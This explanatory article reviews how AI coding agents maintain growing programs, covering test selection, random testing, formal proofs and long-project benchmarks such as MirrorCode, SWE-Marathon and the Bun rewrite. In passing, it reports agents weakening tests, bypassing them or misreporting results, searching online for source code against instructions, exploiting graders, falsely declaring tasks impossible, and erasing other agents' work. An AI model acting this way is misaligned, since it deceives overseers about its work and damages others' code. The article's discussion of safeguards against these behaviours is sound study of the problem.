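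At the launch in October 2026, Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the model's launch announcement. A solution can pass every blocking criterion and still lose points elsewhere, so these scores aren't the shares of changes that maintainers would accept.

One group of criteria tests the skill that the shop's agent needs. The task describes a bug in one part of the code, but a related part has the same bug, and a thorough agent should find and fix both. Cognition gives no separate scores for this group, so readers can't tell from the benchmark how often agents miss the second copy.

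These reviews are consistent with the result that agents work equally well on verified code from either source. A maintainer may reject a change because it is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions, but neither problem necessarily prevents an agent from making the next change. Such code may cause problems for people reading it sooner than it does for agents.

### Whether cleaning up helps

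The simplest remedy is to ask for better code. Orlanski and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. With GPT-5.5, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. By these measures, GPT-5.5's programs were less eroded than the average GitHub project and almost as concise.

But GPT-5.5 solved fewer checkpoints. Its code passed all tests up to that point at 18 checkpoints (9.2%), down from 29 (14.8%). The other two models did about as well as before or slightly worse. Chance may explain part of the drop, but if eroded code had been the main obstacle in these short series, improving the code this much should have raised the scores.

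The prompt led the agents to start with cleaner code, but the code mostly still deteriorated at a similar rate. Only GPT-5.4's code improved from the first checkpoint to the last. A second prompt, which made the agents write a plan first, had a similar but smaller effect on the code. Together, the two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12%.

One set of instructions may not suit every model. In a blog post about two models from February 2026, Orlanski found that Opus 4.6 copied code and let it sprawl, while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction. If an agent already creates too many shared functions, telling it to avoid duplication could make that problem worse.

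A project can also set aside time for refactoring, which means rearranging code without changing what it does. Two of the agents on Carlini's compiler did this kind of work, and the project still stalled, but without a comparison we can't tell whether they delayed this. None of the benchmarks described here includes dedicated cleanup agents or refactoring rounds, so they don't measure how refactoring affects later changes.

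In the shop example, merging the five tax calculations into one function would cut the risk of missing a copy from 23% to 5%. If the merge had a 10% chance of introducing a fault, that reduction would outweigh the added risk the first time the tax changed. If the tax never changed, the shop would have taken the risk for nothing. Cleanup agents should therefore be most useful in code that changes often.

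Researchers could measure the benefit of refactoring by taking programs that agents had built over many sessions, having other agents refactor half of them, and then giving both halves the same new requests. They would need thorough tests to confirm that the refactoring hadn't changed what the programs do. An agent that refactors code needs the same tests, because it might merge two calculations that differ for a good reason.

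## What tests, reference programs and proofs can hold in place

Agents need a way to find out when they have broken working code. Regression tests take the least effort, but each one checks a single input. A reference program supplies the right answer for many more inputs, and a random generator can produce those inputs. A machine-checked proof covers every possible input, but only for properties that somebody has stated exactly.

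### Choosing which tests to run

Running a whole test suite takes time, so agents on large projects often run only part of it while they work. The compiler project's fast option gave each agent its own fixed sample of 1% or 10% of the tests, so that it could compare results before and after a change. With a new sample each time, an agent might not know whether its change had caused a failure or the test had been failing for days. But rerunning a fixed sample never checks the other tests. A given test has a 65% chance of being included in at least one of ten fresh 10% samples, but only a 10% chance if the same sample is run ten times. At the 1% setting, the samples of all sixteen agents together cover only about 15% of the suite, so a merge gate has to run the rest.

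Every line a test prints takes up space in the agent's context window, so Carlini recommends printing a few lines at most and writing the details to a log file. Each error should go on one line with the word ERROR and the reason, so the agent can find it with a text search. He also suggests calculating summary figures in advance so the agent doesn't have to.

An agent can run the tests that its change is most likely to affect, instead of a random sample. The tool in *TDAD* reads a Python project's source code and records which functions call each other, which files import each other and which tests use which functions. It gives the agent a text file listing the related tests for each source file. Tests that use the changed code directly rank highest, but the tool also includes tests that reach it through a chain of up to three calls.

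In the shop example, the delivery test calls the delivery rule, which calls `total`. The tool could therefore have pointed the agent to the delivery test before the agent committed the tax repair. But the tool reads the code without running it, so it misses connections that arise while the program runs.

### Whether the list of affected tests helps

*TDAD* tested Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model running on consumer hardware, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent received either no extra help, instructions to write tests before the code, or short instructions and the list of affected tests.

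| | No extra help | Told to write tests first | Given the affected tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks with a submitted change | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Old tests broken | 562 (6.1%) | 799 (9.9%) | 155 (1.8%) |
| Changes that broke at least one old test | 26 | 25 | 25 |

The list cut the share of broken tests by 70%, but the number of harmful changes stayed almost the same. Most of the improvement comes from two tasks. Without the list, the agent broke all 322 old tests in one and all 80 in the other. With the list, it broke 12 tests in the first and submitted nothing for the second. In the other 98 tasks, it broke 160 old tests without the list and 143 with it.

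The poor result for the test-first instructions is also due mostly to four changes, which broke every old test in their tasks and account for 683 of the 799 failures. When every test fails, the cause is usually something basic, such as a file that Python can no longer load, and running almost any test would reveal it. So the list may have helped mainly by getting the agent to run some tests at all. The researchers suspect that the longer instructions crowded useful information out of the small model's context and led it to edit more files. They warn that larger models may react differently.

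In a second experiment, with a different small model and 25 tasks, the agent solved eight tasks with the list and six without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither version of the agent broke any old tests.

The BOBA-Bench experiment with visible tests is better evidence about newer models. Letting Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 see the tests for finished requests prevented more than half of their failures. Together, the results suggest that agents benefit from having the right tests, but they give little reason to think that telling agents to test more carefully is enough.

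### Unreliable and outdated tests

A merge gate can run the whole test suite even if agents run only part of it. *TDAD* cites a study by Ehsani and colleagues of 33,000 changes that agents proposed on GitHub, which found that failed automatic checks were among the most common reasons for rejection.

A gate that rejects any change that fails a test will sometimes reject harmless changes if some tests fail at random, for example because they depend on timing. Suppose a suite has 1,000 tests and each fails by chance once in a thousand runs. A harmless change would then fail at least one test 63% of the time. If the gate reruns each failed test and rejects the change only when a test fails twice, it would reject a harmless change 0.1% of the time. But a real fault that makes one test fail half the time would get past the gate 75% of the time.

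A false alarm may lead an agent to try to fix working code, as Opus 5.5 did in BOBA-Bench. A project can guard against false alarms by running each new test several times before adding it to the gate.

Tests can also go out of date without failing. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes a change to one function in jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages. Some tests in other parts of the library failed straight away. Another test kept passing only because it removed line breaks before comparing the results, which hid the change in formatting. No test covered the new behaviour. A passing test run would not have revealed the outdated test or the missing one, so the test suite needs maintenance along with the program.

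With a strict gate, an agent also needs more attempts for each accepted change, as expected from the gate formula. In *TDAD*, a Claude Code agent tried to improve the paper's own tool by making one change at a time. The harness undid a change if a unit test failed or if the tool then solved fewer benchmark tasks. It kept four of 15 changes, so the agent needed almost four attempts for each accepted one.

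### Tests that agents write

Agents are fairly good at writing tests when the fault is already known. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collects real regressions from 11 Python projects. In one regression, developers of the monitoring program Checkmk had refactored some code and replaced `None` with an empty list. Later code treated the empty list as real data, so the program reported network links as down when it only lacked information about them. Only one of five relevant tests failed on the faulty version.

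The researchers gave agents a description of the correct behaviour and the change that had broken it, and asked them to write a test. The test had to fail on the faulty version and pass on a repaired version that the agents never saw, with the same result in two runs. The best combination, the model Qwen3.8-27B in the Codex harness, wrote such a test for 64 of 83 regressions (77%). The best repair rate in the main comparison was 57 of 83 (69%).

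These tests are also cheap. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 24 cents per attempt at medium effort and succeeded 64% of the time.

In BOBA-Bench, by contrast, agents wrote whole test suites from descriptions of new features, and the suites usually rejected the developers' correct code. The tasks differ in several ways, but Shi's agents had the big advantage of being able to try their tests on a program with a known fault. On long projects, it may therefore help to have the agent add a regression test with every repair. The suite then grows where the program has already broken, though it still doesn't cover faults that nobody has noticed.

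### Agents that work around the tests

An agent that can edit the tests can make them pass by weakening them. For the delivery test, it could change the expected result from "charges for delivery" to "delivery is free". Or it could leave the test alone and add a special rule to the program for a basket with exactly 45 euros' worth of toys.

While preparing their benchmark, Shi and colleagues had agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash rerun developers' tests on old versions of a program and told them not to change the program itself. The researchers discarded 64 of 522 candidate cases (12%) because an agent had changed the program, bypassed required tests or misreported the results. A project therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's own report of its test results. The 12% isn't a rate of deliberate cheating, because some of these cases may have been clumsy attempts to get a test to load, and the rules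 forbade even that kind of edit. The figure also may not apply to other models or to ordinary programming.

Shi and colleagues had a second model check each agent's record, then reran the tests in a fresh container. *TDAD* made its evaluation script read-only and stored a digital fingerprint of it to detect any change. A merge gate can be protected in the same way if it runs a copy of the tests that agents can't edit. When a request changes the expected behaviour, someone other than the agent then has to approve the new test.

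These measures don't stop an agent from fitting its code to the visible tests. It may do so without intending to deceive, because the tests are the most precise description of the task it has. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* notes that research on automatic program repair has shown that changes can pass their tests and still be wrong. Carlini writes that the check must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". For example, a test that only checks whether Linux starts will accept his project's compiler even though it hands the 16-bit startup code to GCC.

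Hidden tests with different examples can expose such shortcuts. They become less useful each time an agent learns which ones it failed, so a long project needs a steady supply of new examples.

### Comparing with a reference program

Developers of a C compiler can use GCC to check how any valid program should behave, even if nobody has written a test for it. Carlini used GCC to stop sixteen agents from all working on the same Linux bug.

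The kernel was a difficult test because it either starts or doesn't. If Claude's compiler gets twenty files wrong, the kernel stops at the first fault it reaches, so every agent sees the same one. But a kernel can contain files from two compilers, so the new harness compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were probably fine. If it failed, the harness could switch some of them back to GCC to narrow down the cause.

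Suppose the kernel has 2,000 files, Claude's compiler gets 20 of them wrong, and each agent uses it on 100 files chosen at random, compiling the rest with GCC. About 36% of these selections contain no faulty file, so the kernel works. In the other cases, the agent switches half of the 100 files back to GCC. If the kernel still fails, a faulty file is among the 50 it didn't switch; otherwise, one is among the 50 it did. Repeating this narrows the search to a single file after about seven builds. Agents with different selections will usually find different files, so they can work in parallel.

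This assumes that each faulty file causes a failure by itself. Carlini found that some pairs of files failed together, although each file worked when GCC compiled the other. He doesn't describe the faults, but a mistake in passing data between files could have this effect. Suppose one file passes a small number to another in a larger storage space, and one of them has to clear the unused part. If GCC clears it both when passing the number and when receiving it, and Claude's compiler does neither, the kernel fails only when Claude's compiler compiles both files.

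Random selections of files rarely reveal a fault that appears only when two particular files are selected together. A selection of 100 files out of 2,000 includes both files only about once in 400 tries, and there are almost two million possible pairs, far too many to test one by one. These faults therefore tend to show up late, when Claude's compiler compiles nearly all of the kernel.

Simple halving doesn't work either, because each half passes on its own if the two files end up in different halves. Carlini's project used delta debugging, which can also leave out smaller portions of the files, such as a quarter or an eighth. Whenever the kernel still fails without a portion, the search continues with the smaller set until only the files needed for the failure remain.

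The comparison requires a kernel build and a test boot for every step. It also depends on compilers' output being interchangeable file by file, which is unusual for software. An agent rewriting an old web shop could compare the old and new shops' prices for the same baskets, but it probably couldn't swap single files between them.

A reference program can't help with features it lacks, and any program that copies its answers also copies its faults. Successfully booting a kernel also tests only some of what the kernel does. Claude's compiler had already built working kernels for three kinds of processor when random tests showed how much was still wrong with the compiler.

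### Testing the compiler with random programs

The tests came from Csmith and YARPGen, two random C program generators that Regehr's research group developed. YARPGen works out what each program should print. Csmith doesn't, so the tester compiles each Csmith program with two compilers, or two settings of one compiler, and compares the outputs.

According to a report on the project's GitHub page, Claude's compiler got 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs wrong. In these cases the compiler gave no warning and produced a program that ran but did the wrong thing.

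Regehr then ran YARPGen in a loop. Whenever it found a wrong result, he used C-Vise to shrink the program to a few lines that still triggered the fault. He gave these lines to GPT-5.3-Codex, with GCC and LLVM for comparison, and asked it to repair the compiler and add a regression test.

One of the shrunken programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. The compiler had been using a division shortcut on numbers above 2,147,483,647, where it isn't valid. Codex repaired this fault, which may well be what made the program fail. In many of the other faults, the compiler similarly mixed up numbers of different sizes, or numbers that can be negative with those that can't. At least seven of the 11 faults were in steps meant to make the compiled programs faster.

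After the 11 repairs, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no wrong results, and neither did a similar run with Csmith. The Csmith result is more convincing because Codex had worked only on faults that YARPGen had found. If Codex had merely fitted the compiler to YARPGen's programs, Csmith should still have found many faults. If either generator's programs still failed more often than about once in 67,000, a run of this length would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no failures.

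Codex fixed every fault the generators could find, even if some of the 11 faults came from earlier repairs. Regehr had half expected clumsy patches that would lead to chaos.

The method can mislead an agent because two correct compilers may disagree about programs whose meaning the C standard leaves undefined. One of the shrunken programs was of this kind, and Codex went badly wrong trying to "repair" the compiler for it. Regehr noticed and discarded the work, but an unattended agent might have kept it.

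### Why a 99% pass rate can mislead

Claude's compiler passed 99% of most test suites but only 86% of the Csmith programs. One reason is that many suite tests are small and cover one feature, whereas each Csmith program is randomly generated and combines many, so small failure rates can compound. For example, if a program depends on 15 features and the compiler handles each correctly 99% of the time, it gets the whole program right 0.99<sup>15</sup> of the time, or 86%. The match with the Csmith result is a coincidence.

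The agents had also spent two weeks working to pass those suites, but the random programs were new to them. Any fault that made a suite test fail was likely to get their attention, while other faults could stay in the compiler indefinitely. The pass rate therefore mostly measures how thoroughly the agents dealt with those tests.

The original harness could easily have included random testing, since each overnight run checked about 200,000 programs. This would have given the agents new failures to work on once the test suites had few left.

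Testing with the generators would have missed some problems. They use only part of the C language, and Regehr expects more faults outside that part. They produce only valid programs, so they can't reveal that the compiler accepts invalid ones, the weakness Jones found. They also don't check whether the compiled code is fast or small enough, so they wouldn't have helped with the 32 KB limit.

Most programs have no reference program like GCC to compare against, but testers can often check them against a rule instead. For the shop, the rule could be that delivery is free exactly when the prices before tax add up to 50 euros or more. Testing a few hundred random baskets against this rule would very likely expose the faults in both the tax repair and the threshold repair.

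### Proving that a program cannot crash

Formal verification replaces tests on a few hundred baskets with a mathematical proof that covers every possible basket. The proof needs a specification, which states exactly what the program must do, and a model of how the computer runs the program. A proof checker such as Rocq or Lean then checks every step.

Language models suit proof writing because their mistakes do little damage. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. The obstacle used to be the labour of writing proofs. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose proof of correctness has eight times as many lines as the compiler.

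Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds random inputs to widely used software to find crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library.

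The project turned the tests into specifications and proved that the program meets them for every input up to a certain size, not just the inputs tried in random tests. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover 239 entry points and all inputs under 64 MB. They apply only to programs compiled for RISC-V processors that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux.

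The proofs are about the compiled program, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. But the same library compiled for another processor needs its own proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a complete program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs. Frontier models produced that proof with guidance from human experts.

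The work took a few weeks. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of faults that random testing had missed, including one in the XML library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

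Some of the proofs therefore apply to a repaired version of the library. The 123 libraries are only the successes, so they don't show how often such an attempt works. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it couldn't prove.

### What a proof leaves open

These no-crash proofs would not have caught either of the shop's two faulty repairs, because neither makes the program crash. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should say which properties have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He adds that well-known verified systems have had bugs.

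Specifications can be stronger where people have already agreed on exact rules. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's agents to prove important security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal.

The Signal proof runs to about 6.5 million lines, which nobody has to read because Lean checks them. But it rests on about 26,000 lines that model the processor and specify what Signal should do, and Lean can't check those against the real world. If one of them is wrong, the proof may be valid and the software still insecure. People therefore have to review those lines, which are about a quarter the length of Carlini's compiler. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a formal-methods company, conclude in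 *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove and how to model it.

For a growing program, the effort of keeping a proof up to date matters as much as the effort of writing the first one. A proof about a compiled program holds only for that version. When an agent adds a feature, it has to redo at least the affected parts of the proof, and if it can't, it doesn't know whether the program is wrong or the proof needs more work. Requiring a proof before accepting a change could therefore stall a project even when the code is correct.

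But the specification can stay the same while the program and its proof change. The shop's owner could approve the delivery rule once, and the gate would enforce it for every basket in every later version. Agents can also write a program and its proof together from the start. In *log who watches the watchers*, kirancodes recounts how ten agents did this for a version of zlib. Zlib is small and has a fixed standard, so this is only modest evidence for projects whose requirements keep changing.

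### What none of these checks reach

All of these checks depend on somebody knowing what the program should do. The shop's owner may never have said that the 50-euro threshold refers to prices before tax. An agent that writes its own test or specification could just as easily assume that it refers to prices after tax, and even a flawless proof would then show only that the program follows the wrong rule.

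Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults of this kind, where a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. These faults rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. Models can apparently infer some unwritten rules from the code and its purpose. But if an agent suspects, for example, that free delivery should depend on the price before tax, only the owner can confirm it.

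Some requirements may have no exact rule. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state precisely what the engine should do, but what makes a good seat depends on taste and on what users want. A test can check that the shop's checkout button works, but not that customers will find the page easy to use.

Design quality is also hard to enforce. Proofs of correctness don't prevent duplication, since all five copies of the tax calculation could be proved correct. A merge gate could reject functions above a certain complexity, but an agent could satisfy it by splitting a long function into pieces that make sense only when read together, which would make the code no easier to change.

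Finally, an agent can get stuck even when the check is perfect. Carlini's agents, for example, could not meet the 32 KB limit for the 16-bit startup code.

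## How large a program agents have completed on their own

Agents work best when they can look up the right answer at any time. MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, lets them do this and measures how large a program they can write without human help. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The full benchmark followed in June.

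### Twenty-five programs without their source code

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, compression tools and bioinformatics software. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and the original program, which it can run on any input. If the documentation doesn't explain how the program rounds a number, the agent can try a few numbers and see. Running the original doesn't show how its code is organised, so the agent has to design the structure itself.

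The agent has no internet access, but it can run the visible tests as often as it likes. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and on average 34% of them are hidden from the agent. The agent solves the task only if its program prints exactly what the original prints in every test, including the hidden ones, so it can't succeed just by storing a table of right answers. Epoch AI also scores the code in a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original, so the new program can't call it.

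Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees. Gotree has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code in the language Go. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 working hours. That range is too wide for forecasters to learn much from gotree about exactly how long a task agents can manage.

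The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a command that edits dates. Gotree therefore remains unsolved under the benchmark's rule, though Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at the benchmark's launch in June with a solve rate of 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since June, so the launch scores probably understate what agents can do now.

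The launch scores aren't comparable with those on Epoch AI's current leaderboard, which leaves out the small programs. For the leaderboard, agents rebuild 15 medium and large programs in two languages each, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. They get three attempts per task, each with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. In the original paper, agents attempted all 25 programs, used six languages for the small and medium ones, and had no time limit. They could use up to 1 billion tokens per attempt, except on the large programs, where the limit was different.

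### Size, complexity and the last few tests

Agents solved 17 of the 25 programs perfectly in at least one run each, and four more programs had a run that passed over 99% of the tests, according to passages of the paper quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026). The agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and reformats Python code. They also had particular trouble with giac_subset, a mathematics package, and mailauth, which checks where emails really came from.

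Half of the eight unsolved programs were therefore missing only a few details. Such near misses are likely when every test must pass. A program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,001 tests has only a 13.5% chance of passing them all. The other four programs had more wrong with them. Unsuccessful attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests, but for a program like gotree that could still mean 200 failures, enough that a feature could be missing.

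A program's size is a poor guide to whether agents can rebuild it. The paper reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code, nearly four times as many as gotree. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large programs. Both reports could be true if the rebuilt pkl, like gotree, came close enough for the researchers to count it but still failed a test. Line counts can also be misleading. The entry for qsv_select lists 87,000 lines, but the program only selects and reorders the columns of a table, so most of those lines presumably serve other purposes.

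A reader commenting under Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objects that the programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little architecture. If gotree's 40 commands share little code, an agent that repairs one will rarely break another, and it can work through them almost as if they were 40 small programs. The objection is weaker for pkl because it is a language, and users can combine nearly any feature with any other. A change to how pkl handles one kind of value can therefore affect seemingly unrelated programs.

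MirrorCode grades only the finished program, so the scores don't measure how often an agent broke something along the way. But an agent whose fixes added as many faults as they removed could hardly have got gotree down to a single failing test. Opus 4.7 had an original to consult and plenty of tests, and at 16,000 lines its fixes evidently still removed many more faults than they added.

### Why no model solved a ProgramBench task

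*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a very similar benchmark, had produced much worse results a month before MirrorCode's launch. Nine models had to rebuild 200 programs using the documentation and the original program, which they could run but whose code they could not read. No model passed all the tests for any program. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

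| | MirrorCode (June 2026) | ProgramBench (May 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can run | About two-thirds, on average | None |
| Limit per attempt | 1 billion tokens for small and medium programs | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| What Opus 4.7 spent | $251 on gotree | $3.81 per program, on average |
| Programming language | Assigned | Agent's choice |
| Programs Opus 4.7 fully solved | 56% | 0% |

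The typical program in ProgramBench has 8,635 lines of code, about half as many as gotree. The smallest has 212, and a few are huge, such as the video software FFmpeg and the interpreter for the language PHP. The models completed none of the programs, including the small ones, so size can't explain the failures.

The agents rarely came near the official limits, so those limits don't explain it either. Opus 4.7 handed in its work after 93 model calls on average, and GPT 5.4 after 16.

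The visible tests are the most likely reason for the gap. An agent in MirrorCode can see which tests still fail, so it knows that it isn't finished and where to look. In ProgramBench, an agent has to think up its own inputs, run them through both programs and compare the results, and it never learns about the cases it didn't think of. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the four leading agents that Yang and colleagues analysed used 23% to 34% of their actions to try out the original program. Even that much testing was apparently not enough to find every case in a suite of several hundred tests.

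Some of the tests could also be unfair. A language model wrote the tests with access to the source code, so it could have tested behaviour that an outsider wouldn't know to look for. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 programs and found no test that used an undocumented option. Vetto nevertheless released 50 reworked tasks with further checks for duplicate tests, faulty environments and unfair grading.

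Newer models do much better when partial success counts. Opus 5.5, for example, averaged over 90 points in the experiment with helper agents. But every program could still fail a test at that average, so the score doesn't show how many of the tasks Opus 5.5 would fully solve.

### Whether the agents remember the source code

Both benchmarks use open-source programs, and the models have probably seen many of them in training. An agent that remembers gotree's source code has a much easier job than one that has to work it out.

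Epoch AI tested the models for signs of memorised code. Agents rebuilt several programs for which the test found no such signs, and failed on others for which it did. This suggests that memory wasn't the main reason for their success, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. A model might also remember how a program works without being able to recite its code, which the test could miss.

Yang and colleagues required the models to write in a different programming language from the original, which should have made all of them do worse if they had mostly been reciting memorized code. The two Claude Opus models did worse, but three GPT models improved slightly and the rest hardly changed. This doesn't settle whether the models were reciting, since a model could translate code it has memorized.

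Vetto adds that a model that has seen the source code may still be unable to recall it from the program's behavior alone. This seems plausible for a large program, where the agent would need to connect thousands of observations to the right passages of code. Testing agents on a program that was still unpublished when the model's training ended would give a clearer answer.

Looking up the code is a more obvious shortcut than remembering it. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. A majority of nine AI judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly for finding the source code online. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are rough, but they are high enough to explain why both benchmarks normally cut off the internet.

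### Projects of up to 400 hours

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose 20 tasks for *SWE-Marathon* that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One is to write a C compiler in Rust, as Carlini's agents did, and 896 tests compare its results with GCC's. Another is to translate Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, from Go into Rust. Others include building a copy of the workplace chat service Slack and rewriting a 70,000-line Java program in Rust.

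The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts per task, and none reached a 30% success rate. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both from the first half of 2026. Many attempts failed because the agent checked its work poorly, declared the task impossible or stopped too early. In 13.8% of attempts, agents tried to exploit the environment or the grader instead of doing the work.

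The agents also had far fewer resources than Carlini's. They had 2 to 10 hours per task, and an average attempt used 27 million tokens, while Carlini's compiler took about 80 times as many. SWE-Marathon is therefore better evidence of what an agent can finish in one working day than of the largest program it could complete. But more time wouldn't keep agents from stopping early, because an agent that thinks it has finished won't use the time it has left, a problem Carlini avoided by running his agents in an endless loop.

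### The port of Bun

The largest of these projects, a translation of Bun from Zig to Rust, had a much better check on the agents' work and much more human help. Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, with about 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release memory themselves, and its developers kept finding crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated the whole program in 11 days in May. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was assessing his employer's model.

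The old version had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide for the other agents. After a trial with three files, he started on all the files. Within about two minutes, some agents had run Git commands that set aside or erased other agents' uncommitted changes. Sumner had Claude forbid those commands. He then split the work among 64 agents in four copies of the code.

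Agents spent less time translating Bun into Rust than getting the translation to work. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that they translated everything in about two days, but none of it compiled. They fixed some 16,000 compiler errors in about 12 hours. Getting the tests to run and pass on the developers' machines took another two days, and passing the checks required for merging took three more. The whole port would have cost $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

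Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the old version and the new one. The tests contain about a million checks. Two other agents also reviewed every change. They saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

One reviewer caught a mistake in code that closes a connection to another program. The code asked a library to close the connection a moment later but released the memory straight away, so the library would have used the memory after it was released and then released it again. Rust's compiler had accepted this code. Sumner's examples show that review can find some faults that a compiler doesn't, but not what share of faults his reviewers caught. The reviewers in BOBA-Bench missed most of the faults they were shown.

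The developers found more faults after merging the new version. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* mentions 11 rounds of security review by an AI tool, whose findings the team addressed. The team also set up round-the-clock testing with generated inputs. A million checks had still missed some faults, which isn't surprising, since a test suite written to catch faults in Zig code may not catch the ones that a translation introduces.

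This is strong evidence that size alone doesn't stop agents from repairing a program. The new Bun was several times the size of Carlini's compiler, and the agents still got from thousands of errors to a passing test suite in about a week. They couldn't have done so if each repair had, on average, caused another fault. But they had help that Carlini's agents lacked. The old code showed how every function should work, and human developers had already divided the program into sensible parts. Sumner knew that code better than anyone, watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Gergely lists such an engineer and an extremely robust test suite among the conditions for repeating the project.

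### Rebuilding a program and extending one

The cases so far differ in size, in how much the agents could check, and in what happened after the first working version.

| Project | Size | Check available to the agents | Human help during the work | Development afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gotree in MirrorCode | About 16,000 lines in the original | Original program and most of the tests | None | None |
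| ProgramBench | 8,635 lines in a typical original | Original program, no tests | None | None |
| SWE-Marathon | Up to 400 expert hours | Visible tests for most tasks | None | None |
| Bun | 535,496 lines in the original | Old source code and full test suite | An expert supervised | Security fixes, with gradual restructuring planned |

An agent that rebuilds gotree has a full account of what the program must do from the start, so it can read about all 40 commands before deciding how to store a tree. The agent that built the online shop lacked this advantage, because it had to write the function that adds up the basket before anyone had asked for a delivery rule.

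*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested this second situation in November. Its benchmark has 69 tasks, each a series of 5 to 15 large requests. The agent has two to four hours per request and starts each one from the code it left after the last. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then upgrades it one version at a time to 5.5. Version 5.3 introduced a separate type for whole numbers, and dividing 10 by 2 began to print 5.0 instead of 5. An agent that had assumed there was only one kind of number therefore has to revisit all the code that calculates or prints numbers. An agent rebuilding version 5.5 directly would have known about both types from the start.

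Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the individual requests but completing only 18.5% of the series without failing a request. The results depended heavily on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | What should happen to existing behaviour | Solved, all nine models | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making a library faster | Stays the same | 15.0% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| Moving to newer underlying software | Stays the same, with few exceptions | 13.9% | 19.2% | 17.3% |
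| Adding features | Stays while new behaviour is added | 5.1% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Following new versions of a standard | Partly changes | 2.9% | 8.8% | 1.3% |

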